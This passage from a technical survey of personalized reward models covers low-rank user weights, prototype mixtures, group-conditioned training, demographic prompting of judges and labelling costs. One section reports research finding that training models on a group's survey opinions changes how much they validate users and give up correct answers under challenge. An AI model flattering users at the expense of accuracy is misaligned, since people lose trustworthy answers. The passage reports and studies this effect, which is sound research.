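Here e(x, y) is the embedding of the prompt and answer, a list of d numbers from a pretrained reward model. V is a d × K matrix whose columns are directions in the embedding space, and the weights w_u set how much each direction counts for user u. The products e(x, y)ᵀV take the place of the attribute ratings in the previous section, but LoRe learns them from the choices. It fits V and all the weights together by maximizing the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with each user's weights nonnegative and summing to 1. LoRe can also replace the matrix with a small neural network, or adjust the earlier layers of the pretrained model.

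Suppose there are two directions, and answer A scores 1 higher than answer B on the first and 2 lower on the second. Ana's weights are (0.8, 0.2) and Ben's are (0.2, 0.8).

- For Ana, the gap is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so she picks A with probability σ(0.4) = 0.60.
- For Ben, the gap is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4, so he picks A with probability σ(−1.4) = 0.20.

On another pair, A scores 1 higher than B on both directions. The gap is then 1 for Ana, Ben and every other user whose weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they all pick A with probability 0.73. To represent a user who prefers B, LoRe would need another column that points the opposite way, but a model that allows negative weights could use the existing columns.

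In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed a model of this form whose weights can be negative and are limited only in overall size. Sharing directions reduces the number of parameters. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, 1,000 users and 8 directions, separate linear reward models for each user need 4,096 × 1,000, or about 4.1 million, parameters. The shared form needs 4,096 × 8 + 1,000 × 8, or about 41,000.

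Their bound on how far a user's policy falls short has two main parts. One comes from errors in the shared directions and shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. The other comes from errors in the user's own weights and shrinks only as that user makes more comparisons, roughly as √(K/n) for n comparisons. They also prove a lower bound of this order, so more data from other users cannot make up for having too few comparisons from this one.

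The proof requires the users' weight vectors to spread over all K directions. If nearly everyone's weights point the same way, the data contain little information about the remaining directions, and a new user with unusual tastes may not fit any combination of the learned directions. Park and colleagues also analyse a version that sorts users into clusters and trains one policy per cluster. Using fewer clusters gives each policy more data but groups people who are less alike.

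*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* introduces PReF, which also allows negative weights. Fitting directions and weights together is unstable because each depends on the other and many combinations give the same scores, such as when a direction is doubled and everyone's weight on it is halved. PReF therefore penalizes large weights and starts from a singular value decomposition of the table of users' choices. This decomposition works only if several people have judged the same pair of answers. PRISM has no such overlap, so the researchers used language models to simulate the participants and add about 50 judgments per prompt.

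The learned directions can be named afterwards. In a dataset of simulated users with known tastes, GPT-4 read the answers that scored highest and lowest on each of PReF's directions and described two of the directions as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These descriptions closely resemble attributes the researchers had used to create the users.

### Mixtures of prototype users

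Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe a person as a mixture of K prototype users. Each prototype k has an ideal point p_k, and user u has the ideal point a_u = Σ w_uk p_k, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. An answer scores higher the closer it lies to that point:

r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²,

where f is a learned mapping that all users share. Unlike a weighted sum, a distance can express a preference for the middle of a scale. If f leaves a length scale unchanged and the prototypes want lengths of 0 and 4, a user halfway between them wants 2, and answers of length 1 and 3 score equally badly.

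A second version of PAL replaces each ideal point with a direction that depends on the prompt. A user's tastes can then vary from task to task, but only as the prototypes' tastes do, because each user's mixture of prototypes is fixed. In both versions the mixture lies between the prototypes, and Chen and colleagues note that PAL will serve new users poorly if their tastes fall outside that region.

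Their main text experiment again used Reddit summaries with simulated preferences, in which a majority of users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Users in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| P-RLHF, individual offsets | 91.0 | 55.3 |
| P-RLHF, 5 clusters | 91.1 | 54.6 |
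| PAL, small | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| PAL, large | 92.8 | 91.6 |

The large PAL model beat the best earlier method by 1.7 percentage points for known users and 36 points for new ones. The gain for new users comes mostly from extra information, because PAL received 10 comparisons from each of them, while P-RLHF treats all new users alike. The task was also easy, because there were only two kinds of user and one noiseless choice reveals whether someone prefers long or short summaries.

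Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on real people's choices between generated images. On test images that neither model had seen, PAL predicted 70.5% of the choices and an existing model predicted 68.0%. But they report that PAL beats the existing model even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same reward, so personalization can't explain the improvement. When they added red and blue colour filters to the images and simulated two groups with opposite tastes, PAL predicted 95.2% of the choices and a single reward model predicted 75.4%.

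### Learning about a new user

P-RLHF's generic vector lets the system serve new users but does not adapt it to them. PAL can also start a new user at the average of its known users. Adapting the system to an individual requires some of that person's own choices. LoRe, PAL and PReF keep the shared part of the model fixed and use these choices to fit only the user's K weights, so the fit is a small logistic regression.

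Even a small regression can overfit when a user has made only a few choices, because each choice moves the estimate a long way and some choices will be mistakes. Suppose Carla is new, her weights are (t, 1 − t), and she picks A in the pair that divided Ana and Ben. The gap is t − 2(1 − t) = 3t − 2, which is largest at t = 1, so the best fit after one choice gives the second direction no weight. If she then picks an answer that scores 1 lower than the alternative on the first direction and 1 higher on the second, the best fit moves to t = 0.77.

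The system can reduce the problem by asking better questions. A pair in which A leads by the same amount on both directions reveals nothing about t, since every value of t predicts the same choice. PReF looks for the opposite kind of pair. If φ is the difference between two answers' scores on the shared directions, it chooses the pair with the largest value of

φᵀ H⁻¹ φ,

where H is a matrix that adds up what earlier answers have revealed about each direction. The value is large when φ points in a direction that earlier questions have barely tested. PReF then steers a language model to write two answers that differ in that direction. On PRISM with simulated judgments, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

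Another remedy is a better starting point. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, propose Meta Reward Modeling, which learns initial weights w_0 from which a few corrections go a long way. Training imitates the arrival of new users:

1. The system splits each training user's comparisons into two sets.
2. It starts from w_0 and takes a few gradient steps on one set, which changes only that user's weights.
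3. It measures the adapted weights' error on the other set.
4. It adjusts w_0 and the shared reward functions to reduce that error across users.

If w_0 is (0.5, 0.5), the model at first gives Carla a 0.38 probability of picking A over B in the pair that divided Ana and Ben. After she picks A, one gradient step of size 0.2 changes her weights to (0.62, 0.25), which raises the probability to 0.53 while keeping some weight on the second direction. The small number of steps matters because fitting weights to fixed directions is a convex problem, so a fit run to completion would generally end at the same weights from any start.

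Cai and colleagues also give more weight in step 4 to users whose errors remain high, to avoid neglecting unusual people during training. They report that the method outperforms earlier ones when each user supplies little data and is more robust across users. But a high error can come from careless choices as well as unusual tastes, and there is no way to tell which from the error alone.

### PReF's test with volunteers

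Most of PReF's results come from simulated users. After 20 answers from each new user, its personalized responses beat the starting model's 85% of the time. PAL reached 61%, and variational preference learning, which infers a user's vector with an encoder network, reached 80%. The comparison probably favours PReF, because each simulated user had two traits drawn from seven attributes, which suits PReF's weighted sum. In another test, language models simulated PRISM's participants, and PReF reached 76.7% after 5 answers and 80.2% after 10. The policy reached 61.9% when given the participants' own written instructions instead.

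The paper also reports a study with 28 volunteers, which is better evidence because real people made the judgments. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers apiece. PReF fitted a volunteer's weights to the first 15 choices, using directions it had learned from the simulated users. For the other 15 prompts, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The abstract mentions this result alongside a claim that ten answers are enough, but this study used 15 to fit each volunteer's weights.

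The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which suggests that the method worked much better for some volunteers than for others. The study also had no control in which volunteers saw answers adapted to someone else's weights, so part of the 67% may come from changes that most people would have liked.

### Splitting shared from personal preferences

A personalized model can beat a pretrained one without learning anything about individuals, simply because training on the new data improves its picture of the average person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two effects. They keep the low-rank form and split each user's weights into a population term w̄ and a personal term δ_u:

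r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u).

w̄ would be the average of Ana's and Ben's weights, (0.5, 0.5), and their personal terms δ_u would be (0.3, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3). For the pair they disagree on, w̄ alone gives a gap of −0.5 and predicts B for both. Adding Ana's personal term corrects her prediction. Setting every δ_u to zero in a fitted model and measuring the drop in accuracy shows how much the personal terms contribute.

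Training maximizes the likelihood of the choices, with one penalty on the size of Vw̄ and another on the average size of Vδ_u. Unlike LoRe's weights, these may be negative, which mattered for simulated users with conflicting tastes. With a single shared direction, LoRe predicted 50.9% of their choices, no better than chance, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89.0%. With two directions, LoRe reached 88.8%, because it could learn a direction and its opposite.

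The main experiment used 200 Community Alignment annotators with English comparisons, a median of 225 each. The model computed embeddings with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained reward model that predicts 64.0% of these people's choices by itself. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67.0%. Removing the personal terms changed the accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, where ± gives the standard deviation over repeated fits. An improvement of half a point would have been more than twice that standard deviation, so the personal terms contributed nothing measurable and the whole gain over Skywork came from the population term.

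The personal terms still didn't help when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty, so the penalty had not simply suppressed them. The terms also didn't help for the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250. Only 13 of 1,000 user fits with a single direction had a negative total weight, which would mean that the person preferred the reverse of what the population prefers.

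They then repeated the exercise for new users. They fitted V and w̄ to 140 people, held both fixed, and learned only δ_u for the other 60.

| Comparisons from each new user | Pretrained model | Population term only | With personal term | Effect of personal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.654 | −0.0124 ± 0.0129 |
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 | −0.0114 ± 0.0097 |
| 25 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.663 | −0.0034 ± 0.0036 |
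| 50 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.661 | −0.0053 ± 0.0034 |

Fitting a new user on 5 comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. This may be chance, since there were only three repetitions and the spread was as large as the effect, but there is no sign of a benefit at any of the four sizes. For new users, the population term was almost three points more accurate than the pretrained model.

The result was similar on PRISM, which has much less data per person. Across its 1,029 users, a direction fitted to a person's own choices predicted that person's held-out choices about as well as a direction fitted to someone else's choices did.

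### Could the method have found a personal signal?

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could detect real differences between users, since their null result would mean little if it couldn't. They created 60 artificial users, each with likes and dislikes among ten concepts, who judged a common pool of 1,200 answers. At least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Over four runs, a user's own direction was about 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On the real data, the difference was about zero.

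They also planted a signal in PRISM itself. They divided its users into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction, and altered the embeddings so that the preferred answer in each pair lay further in the direction the user's group favored. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the signal to 0.83 with it. PRISM therefore has enough data to detect a signal of that strength.

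The planted signal was strong, though, at half the median length of the difference between two answers' embeddings. If such differences were spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions, a typical one would have only 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so the signal was about 32 times the usual amount. This ratio is only a rough guide because real embeddings are less evenly spread. The artificial users also chose without noise, and the researchers left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. Even so, the method matched only about half of the artificial users to their own direction rather than someone else's.

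### The error in LoRe's published accuracies

When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe on the same Community Alignment data, it scored about 3 points below the pretrained model. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had largely memorized the training data. LoRe's developers published much higher figures, and Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference to a bug in the released code.

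The code stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected answer as a list. The rejected answer therefore had brackets and quotation marks around it, and the model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. The held-out comparisons had the same marks, so the usual check against memorization did not catch this. With both answers in the same format, accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, level with the pretrained model. The code also pulled LoRe's solution towards the pretrained reward direction, but used the wrong part of the network for that direction.

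Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers attributed the discrepancy to the formatting bug in private correspondence. This is their account of the exchange rather than a published correction, but anyone can test the explanation independently by checking the released code and repeating the comparison. The bug affects the data and not the low-rank formula, but it means the published accuracies can't be used as evidence that the formula works on real people. Any later study that reused the same preprocessing would contain the same error.

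### Three readings of the null result

These people may have had few stable personal preferences that affected their choices. The tuning procedure selected the largest penalty on personal terms that it tried, which is consistent with this explanation. In a larger group of 941 Community Alignment users, the population term from one half also predicted the other half's choices within 0.2 percentage points of that half's own term. The two halves therefore had similar average preferences, but the people within them may still have disagreed. The sample also excluded Community Alignment's non-English comparisons, which removed many of the annotators most likely to differ.

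The answers may also have been too similar to reveal differences in people's tastes. If ordinary pairs differ mainly in quality, nearly everyone will choose the better answer. The artificial users avoided this problem because, for each prompt, they judged answers written to be high or low on each of ten concepts. PReF's volunteers likewise judged answers that the system had moved along its learned directions.

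The third reading is that the estimator was too weak, and the planted signals are a poorer test of this than they seem. The embeddings came from a reward model trained to predict pooled preferences, and such training does little to preserve features that please some people and annoy others. If the model discarded those features, no weighting of the embedding can recover them. The PRISM control added its signal after the embedding had been computed, and the artificial users' preferences were defined as weighted sums of embedding features. Both controls therefore show that the method can find a preference that is present in the embedding, but not whether the embedding retains real preferences. Fixed weights would also miss preferences for a moderate amount of a feature and preferences that change with the task.

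The positive results for P-RLHF, PAL and PReF do little to decide between these readings, because most of them rely on simulated preferences or on a language model standing in for the user. The main exception is the result from the volunteers, who numbered only 28. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these data with this representation.

Asking people to judge the same pairs more than once could separate the explanations. If people often reverse their choices, there is little stable preference to learn. If they are consistent and agree with one another, either the pairs don't reveal their differences or the differences are small. If they are consistent but disagree, and the personal terms still don't help, the problem is the embedding or the estimator. PRISM can't be used for this test because its participants wrote their own prompts and did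 not judge the same answers.

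## Conditioning on predefined groups of people

A reward model conditioned on a group label g scores answers with r(x, y, g), so everyone in the group gets the same reward function. A developer can therefore pool the choices of thousands of people who each made only a few.

### Group Preference Optimization

Training a separate reward model for each group requires a lot of data from every group. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) instead uses meta-learning, treating each group as a small prediction task and training one model to solve such tasks from a few examples. The data are survey answers. A question with four options gives four data points per group, each pairing x, the embedding of the question and one option, with y, the share of the group that picked that option.

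Training the method, GPO for short, works as follows.

1. A language model converts every question and option into an embedding by averaging over the tokens. The language model itself never changes.
2. The procedure picks a training group at random and splits its n data points into m context points and n − m targets. It varies m, so the model practises with both small and large contexts.
3. A separate, small transformer reads the context points with their shares and the targets with a zero in place of the share.
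4. The transformer predicts the missing shares, and the procedure adjusts its parameters θ to increase Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_1…x_n, y_1…y_m), summed over the targets.
5. The procedure repeats this with other groups until the predictions stop improving.

The transformer has no position information, so the order of the context points makes no difference. The prediction for each target can use the context but not the other targets. To serve a new group, a developer supplies some of its answers as context and gets predictions without further training. The group label only determines whose answers go into the context and is not itself an input to the model. The predicted y can serve as the reward for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

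The main tests used OpinionQA, which has 500 questions and 22 American demographic groups, and GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,554 questions and 14 countries. Zhao and colleagues trained on some of the groups and tested on the rest, with 15 or 20 context examples depending on the language model. They measured how closely each predicted distribution of answers matched the group's real one. GPO scored 7.1% higher than the next best method on the American groups and 8.4% higher on the countries. The next best method on the American groups was a language model fine-tuned to learn from examples in its prompt, which took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. Separate reward models for each group did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for each group, possibly because they overfitted.

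The test groups were new, but they had answered the same survey questions as the training groups. None of the seven baselines used the training groups' average answer to each question as its prediction, so the scores don't show how much of GPO's advantage comes from adapting to the new group. In an example about climate change, GPO's predictions do differ between six groups in roughly the right way. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the paper leaves long answers to future work.

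GPO also works when the group is a single person. For each of 15 survey topics, Zhao and colleagues took 100 respondents, gave the model 40% of each respondent's answers to 30 questions and had it predict the rest. GPO did better than the alternatives across the topics. Like the methods in the previous section, this conditions on a user's own history, and it needs no demographic category.

### Training for the worst-served group

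Developers can also use group labels to train a single reward model that nobody finds too inaccurate. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all comparisons. Group-robust training minimizes the largest of the groups' average losses:

min over r of max over g of L_g(r).

Here L_g(r) is the log loss on the comparisons from group g. Training can raise the weight of the groups with the highest current loss. The finished model takes no label as input, so users don't have to state their group.

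The example from the first section shows how this differs from personalization. In it, 70% of raters choose the short answer 90% of the time, and the other 30% choose it 10% of the time.

| Training | Predicted probability of the short answer | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.66 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| Group-robust | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Conditioned on the group | 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

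Group-robust training protects the minority by making the reward independent of length. Neither group gets the ranking it wants, because a single score per answer can't rank the two answers in opposite orders. Conditioning the model on the group gives each group its own ranking.

The robust objective is more attractive when a compromise exists. Suppose the majority values short, medium and long answers at 1, 0.6 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that maximizes the average writes short answers, which gives an average of 0.7 but gives the minority 0. A policy that maximizes the worse-off group's value writes medium answers and gives everyone 0.6. The robust objective suits a system that has to give everybody the same answer, such as one that writes public notices, but it still needs data sorted by group. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes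 that MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method for training policies under conflicting preferences, requires curated data from each community.

### From the group to its members

Personalizing by group relies on an inference with three premises:

1. Most members of group g prefer answer A to answer B.
2. User u belongs to g.
3. On this question, members of g differ little from one another.

The conclusion is that u probably prefers A. Survey data can establish premise 1, and the user can confirm premise 2. Premise 3 is the weakest, and it can be badly wrong even when the groups differ on average. Inferring an individual's traits from a group average is a mistake that social scientists call the ecological fallacy.

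If two groups are the same size, each person has a fixed preference, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other prefer A, then the group label raises the accuracy of the best prediction of a person's choice from 50% to 60%. More data from the two groups would make the estimates of their preferences more precise but would not raise the accuracy above 60%, because the remaining disagreement is within the groups. Predictions based on each person's own preference would always be right. The label only reduces the log loss from 0.693 to 0.673, and it accounts for 4% of the variance in preferences (0.01 out of 0.25).

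A group label doesn't improve accuracy if most people in both groups prefer the same answer, because the best prediction is the same with or without it.

Combining labels improves predictions somewhat. If a person has three labels, each of which independently predicts their preference correctly 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right 65% of the time. With five labels, this rises to 68%. Real attributes such as income and education are correlated, so combining them helps less. Each extra label also divides people into smaller groups, until a group contains only one person and its labels act as a user identifier.

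### Demographic attributes compared with identifiers

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained model can learn how the groups people belong to relate to their individual ratings. They added a prediction layer to Llama 3 8B, a design many reward models use, and trained the model to predict the rating a particular annotator would give a text. In the data, 2,614 annotators in the United States gave about 147,000 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text is.

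Orlikowski and colleagues ran four versions of the model 30 times each. One received only the text, one received the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education, one received the text and an annotator identifier, and one received all of these.

For annotators in the training data, the attributes improved predictions on new texts in all five tasks. Identifiers improved them much more, and adding attributes to the identifiers brought no substantial further gain. For annotators not in the training data, the attributes barely improved on the text-only model. Group labels are supposed to be useful for these new annotators, where identifiers can't help.

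The attributes helped mainly with annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set, and gave no consistent gain for the rest. The model had evidently used rare combinations to identify individual annotators, and had learned little about how groups such as women or graduates rate texts. This explains why the attributes helped only with familiar annotators.

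Other studies have reached different results. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic attributes improved predictions of individual ratings, while identifiers made predictions worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in datasets and model designs may explain the conflict, but nobody has established the cause. They also cite evidence that an annotator's background matters most when the text concerns it, as when gay or transgender people judge homophobic comments. A label might therefore be useful for some prompts even if it adds little on average.

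Identifiers could also help reward models less than they help in these rating tasks. Some people rate everything harshly and others leniently, and an identifier lets the model learn this habit. In a comparison, the habit cancels out if it shifts both answers' scores equally. This may partly explain why identifiers helped so much here, while personal weights added nothing measurable in the Community Alignment experiments of the previous section.

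### Naming the group in a prompt

Training on labels is laborious, so developers often write the profile into the prompt of a language model judge instead. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) measured whom this helps, using the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness ratings from the same data. It tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 base models and 12 trained to follow instructions.

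Their score compares the judge's probabilities over the five rating levels with the ratings that a group's members gave the same text. It runs from 0 to 1, and moving a tenth of the probability one level in the wrong direction lowers it by 0.025. Without a profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile brought the base models closer to every group on average. For the instruction-trained models the average effect was about zero, with gains for White annotators and men and losses for Black and Asian annotators and women. The score fell most for Black annotators, by 0.033 over the three tasks and 0.074 on offensiveness. When the profile was "Black woman", the loss on offensiveness was 0.087. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from the profiles.

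The next table shows why. It compares how far each group's average offensiveness rating is from the average of all annotators with how far the profile shifted the instruction-trained judges' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
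| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The Black profile exaggerated a real difference by about half. The profile for women produced a difference that the annotators did not show. Asian annotators rated politeness lower than average, but the Asian profile raised the judges' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt activates a stereotype of the group. They suspect that this comes from instruction training, because the base models lack the same pattern.

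More detailed profiles don't reliably solve the problem. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available attributes on five rating tasks with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with human ratings by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On toxicity, Mistral 7B's kappa rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. Agreement usually peaked at one to three attributes and was never highest with the full set.

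That pattern is partly an effect of selection. With eight attributes there are 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set. The best of 56 results will usually be higher than a single result, even if the attributes have no effect. The failures on politeness are more convincing, because the single result without a profile beat the best of many results with a profile. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that an attribute's influence on human ratings did not predict whether it improved the prompt, as none of 25 correlations was statistically significant.

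These experiments tested judges that were not trained on the labels, so they are stronger evidence against demographic prompts than against conditioned reward models. A trained reward model r(x, y, g) could learn from Black annotators' own choices that a stereotype is wrong. But disagreement within the group would still limit its accuracy.

### Whose opinions reward models already favour

A reward model given no label still fits some groups better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses seven open reward models to score every option of the OpinionQA questions, then converts the scores r_k into shares, exp(r_k)/Σ exp(r_j). It compares these shares with the answers of 60 American groups, and does the same with groups of PRISM participants.

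The match with people in general depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, it ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 for all participants together, where 1 is perfect. The ranking of groups by how well they matched varied less between models. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation averaged 0.67 over all pairs of models, ranging from 0.05 for US citizenship to 0.91 for income groups. The best-matched groups included people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000. Groups with more extreme political views and some religious groups matched worse.

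The shared order doesn't necessarily mean that the models share those groups' opinions. If a reward model scores the options nearly equally, its shares will also be nearly equal, and therefore closest to those of whichever group is most evenly divided. Occhipinti and colleagues separately checked their own data for this kind of distortion. Their judges favoured college graduates, the opposite of Elle's result, so which group a model matches best depends on the model and the task. Elle's models are mostly from 2023, and newer ones may produce a different order.

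Elle also put group descriptions in the reward models' input, in three formats. The descriptions had little effect on how well the models matched the described group (effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15), and most models did better without them. On a test of stereotypes, the descriptions made two of five reward models more likely to prefer the stereotyped text and one less likely. These models had not been trained to treat such a description as information about the user, so the result is not surprising. But a developer can't turn an existing reward model into a group-conditioned one by adding a sentence to its input.

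### Predicting a population instead of a person

Demographic groups are more useful for predicting a distribution of opinion than for predicting each person's opinion. In the 60/40 example, a model that predicts 60% for one group and 40% for the other matches the survey exactly, but its best guess for each person is still wrong for four people in ten. GPO's scores on the American groups and the countries measure how closely it matches such distributions, so a high score does not imply that the model can tell one member of a group from another.

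Wu and colleagues estimate how a whole country would answer a question, without training on any survey answers. Their method always uses age and gender, and lets a language model choose which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant to the question. It forms all combinations of these attributes, drops the implausible ones, and has the language model write several different viewpoints for each remaining group. A second model predicts an answer distribution from each viewpoint. The method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

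On 28,763 country-question pairs covering 131 countries, this reduced the distance from the real distribution by 13% to 25%, depending on the model, compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses models trained on broad communities. Removing the demographic information generally made the predictions worse. Errors in different groups could cancel out in the national average, so Wu and colleagues also checked the groups against individual survey records, which were available for 79% of them. The average distance was 0.267 with several viewpoints per group and 0.381 with one, so treating a group as having a single opinion makes the predictions less accurate even when the aim is to describe the group.

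However, the group predictions were far from exact. Exact predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population, would reproduce the national distribution, apart from errors in the shares. But giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting by population share, and Wu and colleagues found larger errors in the groups with larger weights. They also state that their method predicts populations, not individuals.

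### Side effects of training on a group's opinions

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026; a different lead author from GPO's Zhao) examines whether adapting a model to a group changes more than its opinions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers adapted four small language models to each of 13 American groups, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. They did this separately with a prompt, fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), producing 156 adapted models.

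The training data came from OpinionQA questions rewritten as chat messages, with replies arguing for each option. In each comparison, the chosen reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different one. DPO made every group's model more likely to pick that group's most common answer on new questions, but the gains were unequal. The Democratic models started ahead of the Republican ones, and the gap roughly doubled after training. The women's models gained about three times as much as the men's. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, a DPO model picked its own group's answer 41% of the time and the other group's 28% of the time, compared with 29% for both before training.

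To measure sycophancy, the team used factual questions and posts asking for a verdict on a personal conflict, neither of which revealed the user's group. The effect of training varied by group and by measure. Training on Democrats' answers made models validate the posters more for three of the four base models, while training on Republicans' answers made models validate them less. The models trained on Democrats' answers also gave up fewer correct answers when a user challenged them. Changes in different measures partly cancelled out, so a single sycophancy score would have missed about half of the change.

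"Sycophancy" may be too strong a word for some of this. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has learned a group's views about family duty will judge a family quarrel differently, which is not the same as flattering the person who wrote about it. They also trained each model only once and had no control with randomly formed groups, so they can't say how much of the effect comes from the demographic division itself. Still, a model trained on a group's survey answers may treat users differently in conversations unrelated to the survey.

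The 13 groups also leave people out. The team counted independents with the party they lean towards and dropped those who lean towards neither. It also dropped respondents outside the two gender categories, and it put divorced, separated and widowed people in one group. The training comparisons leave out disagreement within each group, because they mark every option except the group's most common answer as the worse reply. If a group split 60/40, the model would learn to argue for the 60% side, and the comparisons would not show that 40% disagreed.

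### The case for group labels

Conditioning on groups requires little data from each person. If 400 members of a group each answer the same question, a developer can estimate the group's split on that question to within about 5 percentage points, while learning almost nothing about any one member.

Labels also make a system easier to audit. A developer can report accuracy for each group and notice when the model does badly on one of them, as the studies of judges and sycophancy did, whereas a learned user vector has no obvious category to check. This is a reason to record labels in the test data, but a developer can audit an ordinary pooled model the same way without conditioning it on the group.

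The strongest practical argument for group labels is that they work for a person with no history. In the 60/40 example, the label raises accuracy from 50% to 60% before the user has made any choices. Orlikowski and colleagues' result for new annotators is evidence that real demographic labels often improve accuracy much less, though their study measured ratings of texts rather than choices between answers.

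Even where the group label helps, a relevant choice by the user soon outweighs it. Suppose a new user comes from the group in which 60% prefer short answers, and people choose the kind of answer they prefer 90% of the time. If the user's first choice is a long answer, the probability that they prefer short ones falls from 60% to 14%. A system could therefore start from the group's reward function and move towards the individual's as choices arrive. Real choices are usually less informative because two answers tend to differ in many ways, so the group estimate may stay useful for longer than a single comparison.

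Group labels are most reliable when group members differ little. A country label indicates which laws, public holidays and units of measurement apply, and almost everyone in the country wants answers that use them. The label is much less useful for predicting whether a particular resident wants a long or short answer.

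## What the labels cost

Attribute ratings, user identifiers and group labels differ in cost mainly because they differ in how much of the labeling work can be reused across users. An annotator's rating of an answer's verbosity can help a developer serve every user, while one user's choices between answers are mostly useful for serving that person.

### A formula for the cost

For attribute ratings, a simple estimate is

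C = N × A × R × p / (1 − d).

Here N is the number of answers, A the number of attributes, R the number of raters per answer whose ratings the developer keeps, p the price of one rating, and d the share of ratings the developer discards. Developers usually pay for discarded ratings too, so if d is 0.5, each rating they keep costs 2p.

The formula counts rating five attributes as five times the work of rating one. This overestimates the work if raters give all five ratings after a single reading, since reading takes most of the time. But if a developer thinks of a sixth attribute a year later, someone has to read every answer again.

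With user identifiers, each user's choices can only come from that user, so A and R are both 1. The cost is U × n × p for U users who each make n comparisons. It grows with every new user, while the cost of attribute ratings doesn't depend on the number of users. A developer also can't average several raters or throw out choices that differ from other people's, because the model has to learn those differences.

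Group labels cost G × m × n × p, with G groups, m people from each group and n comparisons per person. G grows quickly when a group is a combination of categories. Two genders, five age bands and four religions make 40 groups, so 300 people from each would total 12,000. Training is an additional cost that also depends on the method. Personalized Soups needs 2d training runs, compared with 2^d for training one policy per combination.

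### The cost of agreement in HelpSteer2

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through the data company Scale AI, up from 200 for the original HelpSteer. Three people rated each answer on the five attributes. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. The team then kept the ratings from the three people who agreed most. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about a fifth of the answers needed the extra two.

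The 21,362 answers, each rated on five attributes by three raters, come to 320,430 retained ratings. Wang and colleagues report excluding about half of all annotations, so the annotators must have produced roughly 640,000 ratings.

The extra raters account for little of the discarded half. Keeping 3 raters out of 3.41 discards 12% of the work, and the team's last step, which removed about 10% of the answers, brings the total to 21%. Quality assurance presumably removed most of the rest. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and the vendor removed the work of annotators it distrusted or who often disagreed with the others. The formula omits the reviewers' pay, so it understates the cost of a process like this one.

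The next table shows agreement between raters at three stages, measured by weighted kappa. The weights are quadratic, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

| Attribute | First ratings | After clearer guidelines and checks | After removing disputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
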